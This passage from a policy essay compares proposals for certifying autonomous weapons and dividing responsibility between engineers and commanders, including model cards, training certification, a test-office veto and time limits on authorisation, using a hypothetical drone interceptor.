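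- certification: an Army training body certifies the soldiers who plan for and operate these weapons, through coursework and simulated missions;
- authority: commanders release the weapons, at division level or above for the most controversial and as low as battalion level for others;
- restrictions: a checklist makes staff set flight paths, target types, engagement areas and how long the weapon may run without human contact;
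- accountability: units report and investigate mistakes, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation mishaps.

If a trained staff has planned a lawful attack in this way, Deveraux would count that as the "appropriate" human judgement that US policy requires but does not define. The framework largely assumes that the software works. Deveraux writes that a system too poor at identifying targets is unlikely to reach troops, and leaves that assessment to the existing approvals. The checklist has no item for error rates, and a certified operator who distrusts the software has no veto.

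Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, would have systems checked before a contract is signed. A supplier would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability, and provide a "model card" with the system. The card would describe the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which tests had validated the system, its known failures, and the uses it should not be fielded for. The card is close to a statement of certified conditions, but ARI names no certifier and sets no pass marks. A check before purchase also suits a finished product better than a weapon the Army pays a company to develop, because the software may not exist yet when the contract is signed.

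ARI would also have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement if Congress received notice, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. ARI bases the figure on research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, that suggests people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation. But ARI also argues that operators with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation, which makes the five-second minimum look like a token requirement.

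*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) argues against regulating autonomous weapons as a class, because designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. It proposes assessing each capability separately. A public database would list known capabilities, their uses and their risks. Developers would keep a fuller, mostly confidential record for each system, covering what people should watch for at every stage from design to deployment. For the interceptor, recognition, pursuit and the abort command would have separate entries, with notes on how they affect each other.

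The method is good at exposing vague claims. In a worked example on facial recognition, Conn and colleagues ask what a recognition rate of 96 per cent "means exactly". The method also assigns everyone who works on a system a duty of reasonable care, so investigators can look for the stage at which someone neglected that duty. But as a method of assessment, it sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to refuse a system. If the record showed that the interceptor was dangerous, the decision would stay with whoever already had it.

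| Proposal | Who certifies | Against what | Who permits use | If people disagree | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Manufacturer and military branch for the weapon, a senior decision-maker for the target | Better than human performance, and the law of armed conflict | The senior decision-maker | No procedure | An independent certifier |
| Deveraux | A training body, for people only | Coursework and simulated missions | A commander at a set level | The commander decides | Error rates and software changes |
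| ARI | Not named | Five broad standards | Not settled, apart from the waiver of the five seconds | No procedure | Updates after purchase |
| Conn and colleagues | Nobody | A list of risks for each capability | Existing authorities | No procedure | A power to refuse |

None of the four schemes has a procedure for disputes between an engineer and a commander, although dividing authority between them is most likely to matter when they disagree.

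### A bill with a veto

Senator Mark Kelly's bill of June 2026, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, does settle that dispute. The Pentagon could not field a covered weapon unless the director of operational test and evaluation certified it. The director would have to find that tests had verified that the weapon operates securely, safely and reliably. The director would also have to find that commanders and operators could understand the weapon, supervise or stop it where the design allows, and keep its use lawful. As part of the review, independent testers would attack the weapon with jamming and false signals. The bill requires retesting after any significant software update or change in operational environment, and contains no wartime waiver.

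This is a real veto, but it covers more than engineering, because commanders' ability to exercise responsibility depends partly on training and tactics. It would also give a lot of work to a much reduced office. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of Kelly's bill into its draft defence act, which Congress has yet to pass. That draft would write the existing senior review into law and make the test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated against an adaptive enemy. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

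Kelly's veto would probably not apply to the depot's interceptor. The veto covers weapons that can attack without human supervision, and the bill states that it does not prohibit supervised systems that intercept incoming threats. ARI's five-second rule also excludes time-critical defences, and a House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require human oversight of lethal attacks but exempt missile defence.

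These exceptions make sense because a missile may arrive before anyone can deliberate. But they would relax the new rules for the kind of weapon whose mistakes are best documented. Patriot was a supervised defensive system when it killed three allied airmen in 2003.

### The interceptor under two schemes

Deveraux describes a weapon much like the depot's interceptor, a "drone bubble" of small aircraft that protect a site by flying into enemy drones. A certified operator watches the defending drones on a tablet. The commander specifies in an order when the operator may activate them, higher headquarters can limit the zone, and planners account for friendly aircraft. If attackers are about to overrun the unit, the commander may let the drones continue unsupervised so that the operator can join the fight.

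Suppose the interceptor runs software version 4.2, which testers have tried only by day against open sky. The table compares what would happen under Deveraux's framework and under ARI's model card.

| Situation | Deveraux | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained crew, daylight, open sky | The commander may use it | The card allows it |
| Depot surrounded by woods | The commander may use it once staff complete the checklist | The card excludes it |
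| Open sky, but a medical helicopter is due at nine | Planners should notice and set a limit | The card allows it |
| Developers release version 4.3 | The crew's certificate still holds | The card describes the old version, and ARI sets no rule for renewing it |

The outcomes differ most over woodland. Under Deveraux's framework, the commander can weigh an expected raid against the chance of a wrong attack, but has no figure for that chance and may not know that one is missing. ARI's card would warn the commander that the figure is missing. However, ARI's waiver for commanders covers only the five-second window, so a unit facing a raid would have no authorised way to accept the risk of a wrong attack, even if the alternative was a hit on a barracks.

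In the helicopter case, Deveraux's checklist has the advantage over the model card. No supplier could have listed the helicopter on a card months earlier, but staff following the checklist have to consider friendly aircraft before every mission. The two schemes would work better together. Staff completing the checklist could state whether the planned use falls within the model card and, if it does not, which official has accepted the risk.

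### When the weapon is also the user

All these schemes assume that people can judge a weapon separately from its use. Under British military safety rules, which make the same assumption, equipment is "safe to operate" if its design and maintenance are sound, and people "operate safely" if they have the right training. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a handgun. Engineers certify the gun, and instructors certify that the soldier makes predictable judgements about when to pull the trigger.

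Unlike a handgun, an autonomous weapon has software that decides whether to fire. That software's choice of target is both a property of the equipment and an act of use. An engineer who certifies that the software chooses well has therefore judged in advance what a soldier would otherwise judge on the spot, while a commander who certifies it is vouching for a model that few commanders could evaluate. Either way, one judgement covers both the equipment and its use, so it cannot be divided between two people, and a separate signature from the commander would record only that somebody switched the weapon on.

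In a companion paper, *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024) add a practical side to this objection, arguing that neither existing British authority is equipped to make the combined judgement. Equipment authorities cannot assess learned software with their usual integrity ratings, and training authorities know how to train people but not how to validate training data.

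The commanders who answer for safe operation are no better placed. DE&S (2025), the British defence procurement body, lists duty holders among those accountable for "operate safely". Ministry of Defence (2026) guidance describes duty holding as a way to match accountability for a risk with the authority and resources to manage it. A duty holder can ground the interceptor but cannot retrain it, so their authority over the software's choices is a poor match for their accountability.

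Spayne and colleagues would keep both statements and add a third, that a weapon is "safe to operate itself safely". A new weapon would first get interim accreditation for a specific environment. After a long record of safe use, it would earn full accreditation, which it could lose at any time. They expect that some weapons will never qualify, and want developers to ask early whether a weapon needs autonomy at all. They leave open who would issue the third certificate. Cranfield University's project page, *Safe to operate itself safely*, describes the framework as refined through 20 interviews and still being tested in workshops.

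If the judgements merge, a joint body may seem better than two signatures. Seraphin and Miles, in *Toward a Balanced Approach*, want engineers, policy officials and military users to work together throughout a weapon's development. Their model is the F-35 fighter, whose steering board brought all three groups into one programme office and helped adapt the aircraft for different buyers. Norway's version, for example, got a drag chute for icy conditions. But everyone involved wanted those changes to succeed, whereas a safety certifier must sometimes refuse approval. Seraphin and Miles also report, from interviews with 12 experts, that policy and military voices often overwhelm technical ones, which is a reason to give engineers their own signature even on a joint board.

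### Can a commander sign separately for mission, time and place?

Deveraux argues that machines don't take over the decision, because people still choose the mission, the place, the time and the types of target. One precedent is the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that rested on the seabed and launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Nobody approved the individual shot, but people had decided where to lay the mine and had designed it to ignore surface ships. A commander could have signed off on the location, and an engineer could have signed off on the mine's ability to tell a submarine from a surface ship.

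The two judgements have not merged completely, because either can be wrong while the other is right. The interceptor can perform exactly as certified when the commander should not have launched it, and the software can fall short of its certificate even though the commander chose the time and place well. It is therefore reasonable for different people to answer for the two mistakes.

The reply is weaker when time passes between the decision and the attack. Conn and colleagues point out that a person who decides before the software has recognised anything assumes that the situation will not change before the attack. Suppose non-hostile aircraft appear at random, 5,000 a month at the busy depot and 50 a month at the quiet one. The table shows the chance that at least one has appeared since the commander decided.

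| Time since the decision | Busy depot | Quiet depot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 44% | 0.6% |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 7% |
| 24 hours | Almost 100% | 81% |

A new arrival is not necessarily a problem, since the staff may have expected it and the software may recognise it correctly. But an hour after the busy depot's commander decides, the approval rests on a forecast of the traffic rather than a judgement of the aircraft then in the sky. At the quiet depot, a five-minute limit leaves less time for the traffic to change after the decision.

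Spayne and colleagues' scale of autonomy supports the same conclusion. They treat autonomy as a setting that people should be able to turn up or down, and their two statements converge at the fourth of five degrees, where a system works in a largely unrestricted environment and people rarely override it. The interceptor, with its two-kilometre boundary and abort command, is closer to the third degree, where the environment is defined. Tight limits on area and time therefore leave the commander a substantial decision to sign for.

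Within those limits, the software still picks which aircraft to ram, and neither the engineer nor the commander approves that particular choice. By signing, the engineer certifies an error rate under stated conditions, and the commander accepts that rate for the night. The objection would hold against an unconditional certificate that the software "chooses well", because that would settle the judgment about every later use in advance.

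The reply also depends on people really choosing the limits. A commander who sends a loitering munition to search a whole province for a day has decided very little. The same would be true of an officer who had 100 plans to approve and accepted them all unread, with the area, the hour and the targets proposed by planning software.
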